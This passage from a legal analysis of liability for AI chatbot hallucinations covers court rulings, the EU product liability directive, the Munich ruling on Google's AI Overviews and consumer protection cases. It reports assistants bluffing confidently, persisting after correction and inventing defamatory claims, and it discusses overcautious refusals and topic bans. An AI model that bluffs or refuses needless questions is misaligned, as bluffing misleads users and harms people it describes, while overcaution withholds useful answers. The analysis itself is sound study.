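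CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a report by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, sets out three duties that the court identified:

- The provider must screen strictly for illegal or harmful content.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, with specific warnings for professional questions that affect people's safety or property.
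- It must use standard technical measures to bring reliability up to the average market level, and meet higher requirements in fields such as health care and counselling.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the newspaper report that a provider is at fault whenever it generates illegal content, but need only make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. The court found it enough that the company had used retrieval and put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. Liang said he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money on checking and complaining, but he produced no evidence of a loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

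According to CTILS, the court thought that checking every answer for accuracy was beyond the company's technical ability. That is plausible for a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, but abstaining requires only a usable estimate of confidence, which is much easier than checking the facts. The company could also have easily prevented the bluff from continuing, because the user had told the assistant that it was wrong. Requiring the assistant to look again or admit doubt after a correction would have sacrificed few right answers. The published accounts of the ruling don't mention this possibility.

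The company's lawyer would advise leaving the answers about universities alone and keeping the notices where they are. For high-stakes questions, the lawyer would recommend warnings in the conversation itself. These warnings would at least vary between questions, but they would depend on the subject rather than on the model's uncertainty. In health care, where the court demands more care, a small vendor might find it cheaper to ban the topic.

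### Warnings, error rates and needless refusals

A vendor pays nothing in negligent misrepresentation or defamation if its assistant truthfully says "I don't know" or refuses a question it could have answered. In the Georgia and Hangzhou cases, vendors paid nothing for wrong answers either, partly because they had displayed general warnings. If a vendor pays no damages in any of these three situations, it will choose between them on commercial grounds. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues preferred even false answers to refusals, so commercial incentives may well favour bluffing.

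A court that compares costs with benefits will find warnings attractive because they cost the vendor almost nothing, but their benefit is harder to establish. In the earlier example, answering all 100 questions has a total value of 20, against 56 if the assistant abstains on the weak ones. If a blanket warning leads users to disregard a quarter of the answers without knowing which are wrong, the total falls to 10, because they discard mostly right answers. If users ignore the warning, the total stays at 20. A warning does more good if it prompts people to check the answers that matter, as Riehl did. But a court that credits the warning without asking how users respond will give the vendor the same protection in all three cases. If a statute already requires the warning, displaying it is also poor evidence of unusual care.

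The *Moffatt* decision and the published accounts of the other two rulings mention no error rate. "Industry-leading" compares OpenAI's efforts with those of its rivals, and a company can lead its industry while its product is often wrong. Goldman points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. The Hangzhou standard of the average market level has a related weakness, because an assistant that guesses will meet it if its competitors guess just as much. American judges have a precedent for demanding more. In 1932 Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. He held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

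Needless refusals enter this analysis only through the vendor's defense. A vendor defending a wrong answer can point to the right answers its assistant would also have withheld, because losing them is part of the burden of abstaining. All three claimants complained about false statements, so the courts had no reason to ask how often the assistants refused unnecessarily.

Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* concludes from recent cases in China, Germany and the United States that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing hallucinations. But the providers won in both *Walters* and the Hangzhou case, where fairly general evidence of effort satisfied the courts. Courts can also bypass the question of care by treating the output as the provider's own statement, as in the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews.

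### The case for keeping negligence

Courts could apply negligence better, so these rulings don't show that it is the wrong rule. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends it as the main basis for holding AI developers liable. He asks how freely a developer should let its model discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the information for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model "clam up far more often than is desirable". Making it pay only when the decision to give the information was unjustified aligns its interests with society's. In the invented example, the threshold is 0.886 under the first rule and 0.76 under the second.

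Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise AI to reflect its wider benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't reduce the incentive to refuse a particular question. The formula for the answer threshold supports his point, since a lump sum that a vendor receives whether or not its assistant answers leaves the threshold unchanged. A subsidy of 0.7 for each right answer would lower the threshold from 0.886 to 0.765, but an official would have to count the right answers. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will enact such a finely targeted scheme.

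He concedes that negligence law also makes developers too cautious, because courts make mistakes, lawsuits are expensive and defendants settle claims they might have won. He thinks judges can reduce this excess caution by ruling early that a developer owed no duty, or that no jury could find it careless.

Negligence also has a large gap for purely financial losses like Moffatt's. Common-law courts generally recognise no duty to avoid causing them unless the parties have a special relationship, for example through a contract. Moffatt had such a relationship with Air Canada, but if the airline had licensed its chatbot from a developer, Moffatt would probably have had none with the developer, which sets the training rewards. Ramakrishnan discusses a customer who loses money by relying on an offer made by a small business's malfunctioning AI representative. He sees a plausible argument for letting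 the customer recover from a careless developer, but courts would have to create that duty for developers.

### When a bluff could count as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan's other main proposal concerns proof. Walters had no expert to counter OpenAI's, and Ramakrishnan explains why claimants may struggle to find one. Many specialists have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on those developers for access to the models.

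Under his malfunction doctrine, a claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for her but would not have to. A more aggressive version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care. Courts already draw inferences of this kind under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how the warehouse had been careless.

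For medical chatbots, Ramakrishnan distinguishes between hallucinating plainly inaccurate information, which is a clear malfunction, and suggesting a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. This comes close to the distinction between bluffing and honest error. Under a negligence standard based on this distinction, a vendor would be more likely to be liable for the assistant's bluffs, no more likely to be liable for its well-founded mistakes, and still safe when it said that it didn't know. This standard gives vendors a better reason to prefer abstaining to bluffing than any other version of negligence considered so far.

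The match is imperfect, however, because plain inaccuracy depends on how an answer looks to other people, while bluffing depends on the evidence available to the system. Language models are very good at inventing plausible answers. A made-up diagnosis that sounds reasonable might therefore not count as a malfunction, and an excessive refusal would hardly ever count as one.

Ramakrishnan suggests two more exact definitions. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Bluffing fits the tort of deceit fairly well, because deceit includes making a false statement without caring whether it is true. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation, but vendors can reply that they tell every user to expect mistakes.

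He also warns that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the harm their systems do. This is a particular problem for abstention, because a developer needs to measure its model's confidence to set a sensible threshold for declining to answer. If it records the confidence of every answer, those records could show a court that it let the model answer a question about drug doses at 55 per cent confidence. If it never measures confidence, it leaves no such evidence and may look no worse than the market average.

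### Whether courts will ask the right question

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) doubts that courts will look closely enough for negligence to work as its defenders hope. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects that in AI cases they will likewise check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with those features at all.

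Displaying a warning and using retrieval are like driving sober, while letting the assistant answer a type of question that it gets right only 60 per cent of the time is like making the trip. *Walters* and the Hangzhou ruling fit Weil's prediction, because Cason rejected the argument that releasing ChatGPT was negligent and the Hangzhou court looked for techniques common in the industry. *Moffatt* doesn't fit, because Rivers found Air Canada careless without considering any techniques, though the airline had not told him of any.

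Weil prefers strict liability, which gives a company a reason to take every precaution worth its cost to the company, including those no judge would think of. He accepts that customers can put some pressure on a vendor by leaving, but he is most concerned about third parties, who can't. Even customers may put little pressure on a vendor to stop bluffing, since many of them won't discover that an answer was false. But under strict liability, a vendor that captures little of the benefit of its answers may refuse too much.

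Ramakrishnan writes that under negligence the developer's interests match society's "by hypothesis", assuming that courts can tell a justified answer from an unjustified one. His rule produces the right threshold if they can, but if they check only for warnings and standard techniques, a vendor can meet the standard cheaply and let its assistant guess.

Courts could take a less narrow view if claimants brought better evidence. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, one of which declined to answer more often and so gave far fewer wrong answers than the other and only slightly fewer right ones. A claimant injured by the less cautious model could use those figures to argue that a workable precaution existed, without claiming that OpenAI should never have released a chatbot. For catastrophic harms, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that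 omitted a safety precaution used by at least one comparable company. If a legislature extended this to ordinary wrong answers, the most cautious vendor would set the standard instead of the average one. Courts would then have to check that this vendor was declining the right questions and not simply refusing more often.

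## Strict liability and liability for a provider's own statements

Under strict liability, a vendor pays if a wrong answer caused a kind of harm the law compensates, however careful the vendor was. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the vendor was as cautious as its competitors, or whether its assistant declined the right questions.

The vendor can then save money by making the assistant right more often or by having it answer less often. Strict liability also removes the problem of proof that makes negligence so awkward here. A claimant can't see how confident the model was, and she no longer needs to. Suppose again that each wrong answer does 4 units of harm. A vendor that pays for all of it can expect to pay 2.4 for an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being right and 0.2 for one with a 95 per cent chance. The law treats a bluff and an honest mistake alike, but weak guesses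 cost the vendor twelve times as much because they are wrong twelve times as often. And since the vendor will pay anyway, it has little to fear from records showing that its model was unsure. (Punitive damages, where courts award them, are an exception.)

A fully liable vendor may refuse too often, as in the invented example, because it usually faces no liability for staying silent. The loss of useful answers is likely to be greatest where errors do serious harm and the vendor earns little, such as when someone asks a free assistant about a medicine.

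That is how a rule would work if it made vendors pay for every harmful error. The laws that people call strict are narrower.

### What the new EU directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. Software now counts as a product, even if people only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free assistant is covered as long as the vendor supplies it commercially.

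Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, data used for work, or purely financial loss.

| Result of a wrong answer | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A passenger misses a refund | No, the loss is purely financial |
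| A patient takes too much of a drug and is injured | Yes |
| A user runs a faulty command and loses family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| A law firm runs the same command and loses its files | No |
| Customers avoid a business because of a false accusation | No |

Even where the answer is yes, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The table shows that the share of the harm a vendor pays for can vary greatly by subject. If no other law applied, a vendor would have reason to make its assistant more cautious about medicines but little reason to stop it guessing about refunds. That might be sensible, since injuries are usually worse than lost fares, but withholding medical information can also harm people.

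A vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This will be difficult for a vendor that warns every user about mistakes, although it might argue that a particular kind of mistake was unknown. Member states can remove this defence for specific categories of product. A vendor can also argue that the defect arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software still under its control. That exception should apply to most assistants that run on a vendor's own servers.

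Warnings are much less useful to vendors under the directive than they were in *Walters* or the Hangzhou case. According to its preamble, a warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe. Courts can reduce damages if the user was careless, so a specific warning that she ignored may still matter. They can't reduce damages because a third party was careless, so a doctor's failure to check the answer wouldn't reduce what the vendor owes an injured patient. The vendor also can't exclude liability in its terms of service.

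The directive also covers companies further up the supply chain than the ruling against Air Canada did. If a deployer builds a defective model into its assistant, an injured person can sue both the deployer and the developer. Whichever company pays can try to recover the money from the other, although the deployer may have agreed in advance not to recover it from a small developer. In theory, this gives the developer, which sets the training rewards, a reason to improve them rather than leave the deployer to ban topics.

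The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring them under the new ones. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* also gives that date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured user would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

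### Whether a wrong answer is a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A false sentence doesn't obviously fit this definition, and the preamble states that information is not a product. Vendors will cite that line, along with the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021).

That case began with a health column in an Austrian newspaper, which recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 directive. It reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium, so the mistake was unrelated to the newspaper's own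 characteristics. The publisher was not strictly liable, nor would the printer or the columnist have been, although national law could still make them liable for fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

A vendor would compare its software to the newspaper and the assistant's answer to the column. But a newspaper prints what its columnist writes, whereas an assistant's software composes the advice itself, so the error comes from the way the product works. The directive's preamble has passages that support each side. It excludes the content of media files and e-books, but it also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". And it holds manufacturers responsible for a product's harmful behaviour if they designed the product so that it can develop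 unexpected behaviour.

Suppose an assistant gives the same horseradish advice. If it quotes the column word for word, the vendor's position is close to the newspaper's. If the column says minutes and the assistant changes this to hours, the software introduced the error. A court that made this distinction would more readily find a defect when an assistant bluffs than when it accurately repeats someone else's mistake. That would be sensible for the purposes of this report, but a judge could equally well decide that both answers are just information.

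A claimant would have a stronger case if she argued that the software's threshold for answering was defective, because it gives medical instructions even when the model has poor grounds for them, than if she challenged the answer itself. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which may include what it knows about how confident the model was. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

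The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An invented drug dose may look ordinary, so claimants will probably find the rule on technical complexity more useful. They also can't prove a defect solely by pointing to a more cautious rival, since the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another one defective.

Having to prove a defect brings back some of the problems of negligence. Records of low confidence could again hurt a vendor, and a court must again decide how much caution people can expect. But the directive judges products by their safety, not their fitness for use, so an assistant that refuses too much is rarely defective. The main exception is a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm.

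### Garcia and American product law

American courts have also separated products from the information in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass. An AI assistant has something in common with both the book and the charts, because people use it as a tool but its output is prose.

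*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to companion chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

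At that early stage, Conway didn't have to decide whether the app was defective or whether a defect had caused the death. She also declined, for the time being, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Those questions never reached a jury because Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026. Her decision doesn't bind other courts.

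It also applies less clearly to wrong answers. A lawyer can describe a missing age check without mentioning anything the chatbot wrote. An answer threshold is part of the design too, but it only determines which sentences users see, so a vendor would argue that a complaint about the threshold is really a complaint about expression.

Even a claimant who won that argument might not get strict liability. Sharkey (2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*) explains that American courts reserve strict liability mainly for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a hairline fracture. When a claimant challenges the design itself, most courts weigh its risks against its benefits. A more demanding version of this test, which few courts have adopted, requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the useful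 features.

A model that guesses because its training rewarded guessing is working as designed, so a claimant would probably have to argue that the design itself is defective. The claimant could propose the answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tested, and the vendor could respond by showing how many correct answers the check would lose. American product law therefore gives useful answers more weight than true strict liability does, but, like negligence, it depends on how well a court weighs the tradeoff.

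Sharkey, a law professor, nevertheless wants courts to treat AI as a product, because it can do harm on a massive scale. She adds that lawsuits force companies to find out about their products' risks. The prospect of lawsuits encourages drug companies, for example, to keep monitoring medicines after regulators approve them. For assistants, this could mean measuring how often answers are wrong at each level of confidence, although Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage such research.

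The traditional objection to strict liability is that courts don't impose it on services. Sharkey quotes Justice Roger Traynor, who was referring to professionals who "sell their services for the guidance of others" in their financial and personal affairs. Many people use AI assistants for the same kind of guidance. Sharkey considers the distinction between products and services too formal for AI, but a vendor could reasonably ask why its software should face a stricter rule than a human adviser.

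### The Munich publishers

German law offers a different route to liability without fault, at least for false statements that damage a reputation. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Google in a case about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google displays with its search results (LG München I, 2026).

In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview said the publisher was known for dubious business practices and connected it with unrelated companies. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February.

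Germany's Federal Court of Justice had previously held that an ordinary search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply this rule to the overviews and treated them as Google's own statements. Google's system had summarised the results in its own words and structure. More importantly, it had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't have sued the owners of those pages over claims the pages didn't contain, so the old rule might have left the publishers with no remedy.

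The claimed connection was therefore a bluff, but the ruling covers more than bluffs. Google argued that some of the other accusations came from customer reviews. The court held it responsible for those too, because it had reworded them as its own statements and couldn't show that they were true.

The judges ordered Google to stop making the claims, which didn't require finding it at fault. They awarded no damages, which would generally require fault under German law. If Google repeats the banned claims, it faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros per violation, payable to the state, but only if the breach is culpable. So the first false overview cost Google mainly legal fees, including 80 per cent of the court costs, but repeating a few particular claims about two companies could now be very expensive. In theory, this encourages Google to deal with complaints quickly, but it gives Google much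 less reason to require more confidence before its AI makes claims about companies that haven't complained.

By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for the same search had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company often mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a machine learning update. The warning was more useful than a refusal because it corrected the original mistake. However, this is only one example, and Google was being sued at the time.

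At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

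Google also argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. The judges thought Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. This would test for bluffing fairly directly, but it could also remove many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. Overviews that used Google's Gemini 3 model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly, but the linked sources did not support 56 per cent of the correct answers. If Google suppressed every unsupported overview, it would lose about 51 correct answers for every 100 questions. It could avoid much of this loss by finding better sources, or by applying the test only to damaging claims about people and companies.

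The judges gave little weight to the loss of overviews because users would still have the ordinary search results. That reasoning is reasonable for a search engine, but it would be less convincing for an assistant that doesn't provide a list of links, because its users lose more when it declines to answer.

Google told Reuters that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), and in June it described the decision as not yet final. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals about interim injunctions like this one, so it may address the issue first in another case. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, points to a May 2026 ruling from Hamm under unfair competition law, where the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. He also cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication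 and a Frankfurt ruling on AI Overviews, and sees the German courts converging. The Frankfurt court, however, accepted the principle but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false (PPC Land, 2026).

### Whether a hedge would have helped

The Munich judges said that the overview gave no sign that its content might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The rest of the judgment makes it doubtful that a more hesitant overview would have been lawful, although this remark could suggest that it would.

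One of the two overviews was slightly more hesitant and opened with the claim that there were "indications" of scams. The court banned that claim too in relation to the main publisher, but its reasoning focused on the bolder wording, so the judgment doesn't show how much difference a hedge might make in other circumstances.

German law protects opinions more than factual claims, and a conclusion that readers recognise as conjecture normally counts as an opinion. But Google lost even though the judges classified the statement about dubious business practices as an opinion. The opinion rested mainly on the false connection with other companies. The judges also gave it less weight as free expression because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction. Adding "possibly" to the conclusion would have left the false connection in place.

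A blanket warning would probably have helped Google little more, since the judges had rejected the argument that users know to be careful. Google would have needed to express doubt about the connection itself. It could have said that complaints existed about companies with similar names, but that nothing in the sources linked them to this publisher. That would have been true and would have answered the user's question better than showing no overview. The ruling therefore gives Google a reason to be specific about what its sources don't support, but hardly any reason to add vague caveats. Showing no overview would be just as safe for Google as being specific.

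### Accurate information about people

As evidence of real complaints, Google submitted reviews in which customers described unfriendly staff and paying for subscriptions they never received. The court said that anonymous reviews alone don't prove what they allege, and it placed the burden of proving the damaging factual claims on Google. A vendor in this position has to consider both whether a statement is likely to be true and whether it could prove the statement in court. A cautious assistant would therefore leave out such complaints even if some were justified.

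The law professor Eugene Volokh described this danger in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. He was discussing negligence, but most of his argument applies at least as strongly to strict liability. A few well-founded lawsuits will encourage many weaker ones, and a company has to pay to defend itself even when it wins. Juries may struggle to judge between rival experts and may decide that even the best possible design was unreasonable. Companies will therefore limit what their assistants write, especially about named people, in the extreme case by filtering out a person's name. Users will then lose accurate information along with the false.

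Volokh adds that a newspaper is in a better position than an AI company because a reporter can take extra care with one story and knows that the law protects stories about politicians more than those about private citizens. Volokh thought that an AI system probably couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, so its answers about officials might become as cautious as its answers about everyone else. This part of the argument is weaker now because current models can easily recognise a senator, although even judges disagree about who else counts as a public figure.

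Like Sarel, he worries about small companies, which may be unable to get insurance. One possible answer is to keep liability for careless design when it causes physical injury or property damage, but not when it damages someone's reputation. The EU directive makes a similar distinction, though it does not change national laws on reputation.

Volokh himself replies that carmakers and other manufacturers face the same costs and the same unpredictable juries, and the law doesn't exempt them for the sake of innovation. He adds that the threat of liability pushes companies to design safer products. He quotes Justice Byron White, who observed that businesses outside the media must pay for the damage they cause "as a cost of doing business". Volokh calls the question hard but thinks existing legal principles support at least some claims against AI companies.

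White's point is a good answer to a company that complains of unfairness, but a weaker answer to the worry that people will lose useful information. A carmaker captures much of a car's value in its price, so it will usually keep selling cars even if it has to pay for some accidents. A vendor earns very little when its assistant correctly tells a tenant that a landlord has a record of keeping deposits. If the landlord might sue, the vendor may well withhold the answer, even when it is almost certainly right.

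The size of this loss depends on which errors the law penalises. Volokh considers the claims against AI companies strongest when an assistant fabricates a quotation, or when it keeps repeating one after somebody has reported it. A vendor can prevent many such errors by checking quotations against their sources and acting on complaints, without giving up much accurate information. The Munich judges did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. A rule that required checks only after a complaint would protect most accurate answers about people, but it would also let the assistant bluff about anyone who hadn't complained, including people who never learn what it wrote about them.

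## Consumer protection: accuracy claims and warnings

A consumer protection case usually begins with something the vendor wrote about its assistant in an advertisement, on a sign-up page or below the chat window, rather than with something the assistant wrote, as in the lawsuits described so far. If an assistant answers 84 questions in 100 correctly and its vendor plainly states that figure, the vendor is unlikely to get into trouble under these laws. If the vendor advertises 95 per cent accuracy instead, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed.

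### Closing the gap between claim and product

The vendor's legal exposure comes from the gap between advertised and actual reliability. It can close the gap by improving the assistant, having it abstain more often or promising less. Suppose the vendor advertises 95 per cent accuracy for the assistant in the 100-question example, and the assistant is far less accurate than that on its 20 weak questions. As before, the vendor earns 0.3 from a right answer, loses 0.1 from a wrong one and loses 0.2 when the assistant declines to answer.

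| Vendor's response | Accuracy of the answers given | Effect on the vendor | Total value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on the weak questions | 95% | Loses 5.2 | Rises from 20 to 56 |
| Improve the weak answers to 95% | 95% | Gains 4.4, less the cost of improving them | Rises from 20 to 75 |
| Advertise 84% instead | 84% | Loses the business that the higher figure brought in | Stays at 20 |

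The vendor will make the assistant abstain only if the 95 per cent claim brings in more than 5.2 for every 100 questions and improving the weak answers would cost more than 9.6. Otherwise it will improve the product or change the advertisement. Changing the advertisement is quick and needs no engineers, but it helps users only if they then treat the weak answers with more care.

Banning a topic doesn't help a vendor that has advertised an accuracy figure, because accuracy stays at 84 per cent and the claim is still false. A ban does get rid of damages, so consumer protection law gives this vendor a better reason than damages do to abstain question by question. But a vendor can also meet an accuracy claim by refusing far too much, as the overcautious Llama model's low error rate suggests. Only a claim about coverage, such as "answers any question about your benefits", would make needless refusals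 a breach as well.

A fine for false advertising also differs from damages because it doesn't necessarily grow with each wrong answer, so it may leave w, the vendor's cost of a wrong answer, almost unchanged. A vendor that made no false claim doesn't face such a fine, however often its assistant bluffs.

The main exception is an assistant that describes its vendor's own products. When an airline's chatbot invents a ninety-day refund window, the false answer is a statement to a customer about what the airline sells, so a regulator wouldn't need an advertisement about the chatbot to bring a case. Making weaker claims about the chatbot's accuracy would do little to correct what it said about refunds.

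### DoNotPay and Pieces Technologies

DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot's legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check their quality. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

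The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 on 16 January 2025 to approve the final order against DoNotPay. The company must pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence (FTC, 2025). It can meet the advertising requirement by removing the claim, without making the chatbot more accurate or having it decline difficult questions.

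Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI products for health care, advertised a "hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such claims were inaccurate and potentially put patients at risk, and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none. Instead, it must clearly disclose information about its output metrics in its advertising and marketing for five years, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

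A rate that low is very hard to establish. If a company checked 300,000 outputs and found no hallucinations, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The rate would also depend heavily on how hallucinations were defined. A vendor that wants to advertise a number therefore has to measure its errors carefully, so consumer protection law encourages the kind of measurement that Ramakrishnan feared liability would discourage. But this applies only to vendors that want to make a claim, and it is still cheapest not to measure or advertise accuracy.

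Even a well-supported accuracy figure can mislead if it measures the model alone and not what people achieve with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments, describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Tested alone, the AI models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. The models are now old, but a vendor could still truthfully advertise the first kind of figure, and most customers would probably take it as a guide to how well they would do themselves.

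### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The suits cover much more than wrong answers, but they include the claim that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleged deception, saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives such advice. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

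The states have yet to prove any of this. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that it will keep adding safeguards. ("Industry-leading" is also a description of a product, and a regulator could ask for the evidence behind it.)

Florida and Texas brought similar suits. Florida alleged on 1 June 2026 that OpenAI had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Texas alleged that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

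"Safe" is a much vaguer claim than "less than 0.001 per cent". Nobody can say how many bad medical answers in a million would make "safe" false, so OpenAI can't work out how often ChatGPT would have to decline to answer for it to be true. If courts accept a few alarming conversations as enough proof, OpenAI could best protect itself by no longer calling ChatGPT safe, or by having it say much less about medicine. Declining only the questions ChatGPT is likely to get wrong would be better for users, but it would still let through the few dangerous answers a prosecutor would need.

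Many American consumer protection laws also ban unfair practices, which might lead a court to consider an assistant's good answers as well as its bad ones. Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This resembles the negligence test, and a vendor could defend itself by showing how much its medical answers help people. That defence doesn't work against a deception claim, because a false statement about a product is unlawful even if the product does a lot of good.

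Payments could be far larger than DoNotPay's $193,000. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state over harm to children on its platforms. A company facing a payment that large might redesign its product as well as its advertisements. But the Meta case concerned features that states said were addictive, so it is weak evidence of what a court would award for wrong answers.

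The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands reportedly cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law, and it is too early to tell whether the commission will examine how often assistants guess.

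### Italy's permanent notices

In 2025, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) opened cases against three vendors for failing to tell users clearly enough that their AI assistants invent things. One was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot. DeepSeek hadn't advertised in Italy beyond posting news on its own social media channels, so it had no exaggerated advertising claims to correct. But the authority treats a decision to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the user pays nothing, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) explains, and a vendor can distort that decision by leaving out important information.

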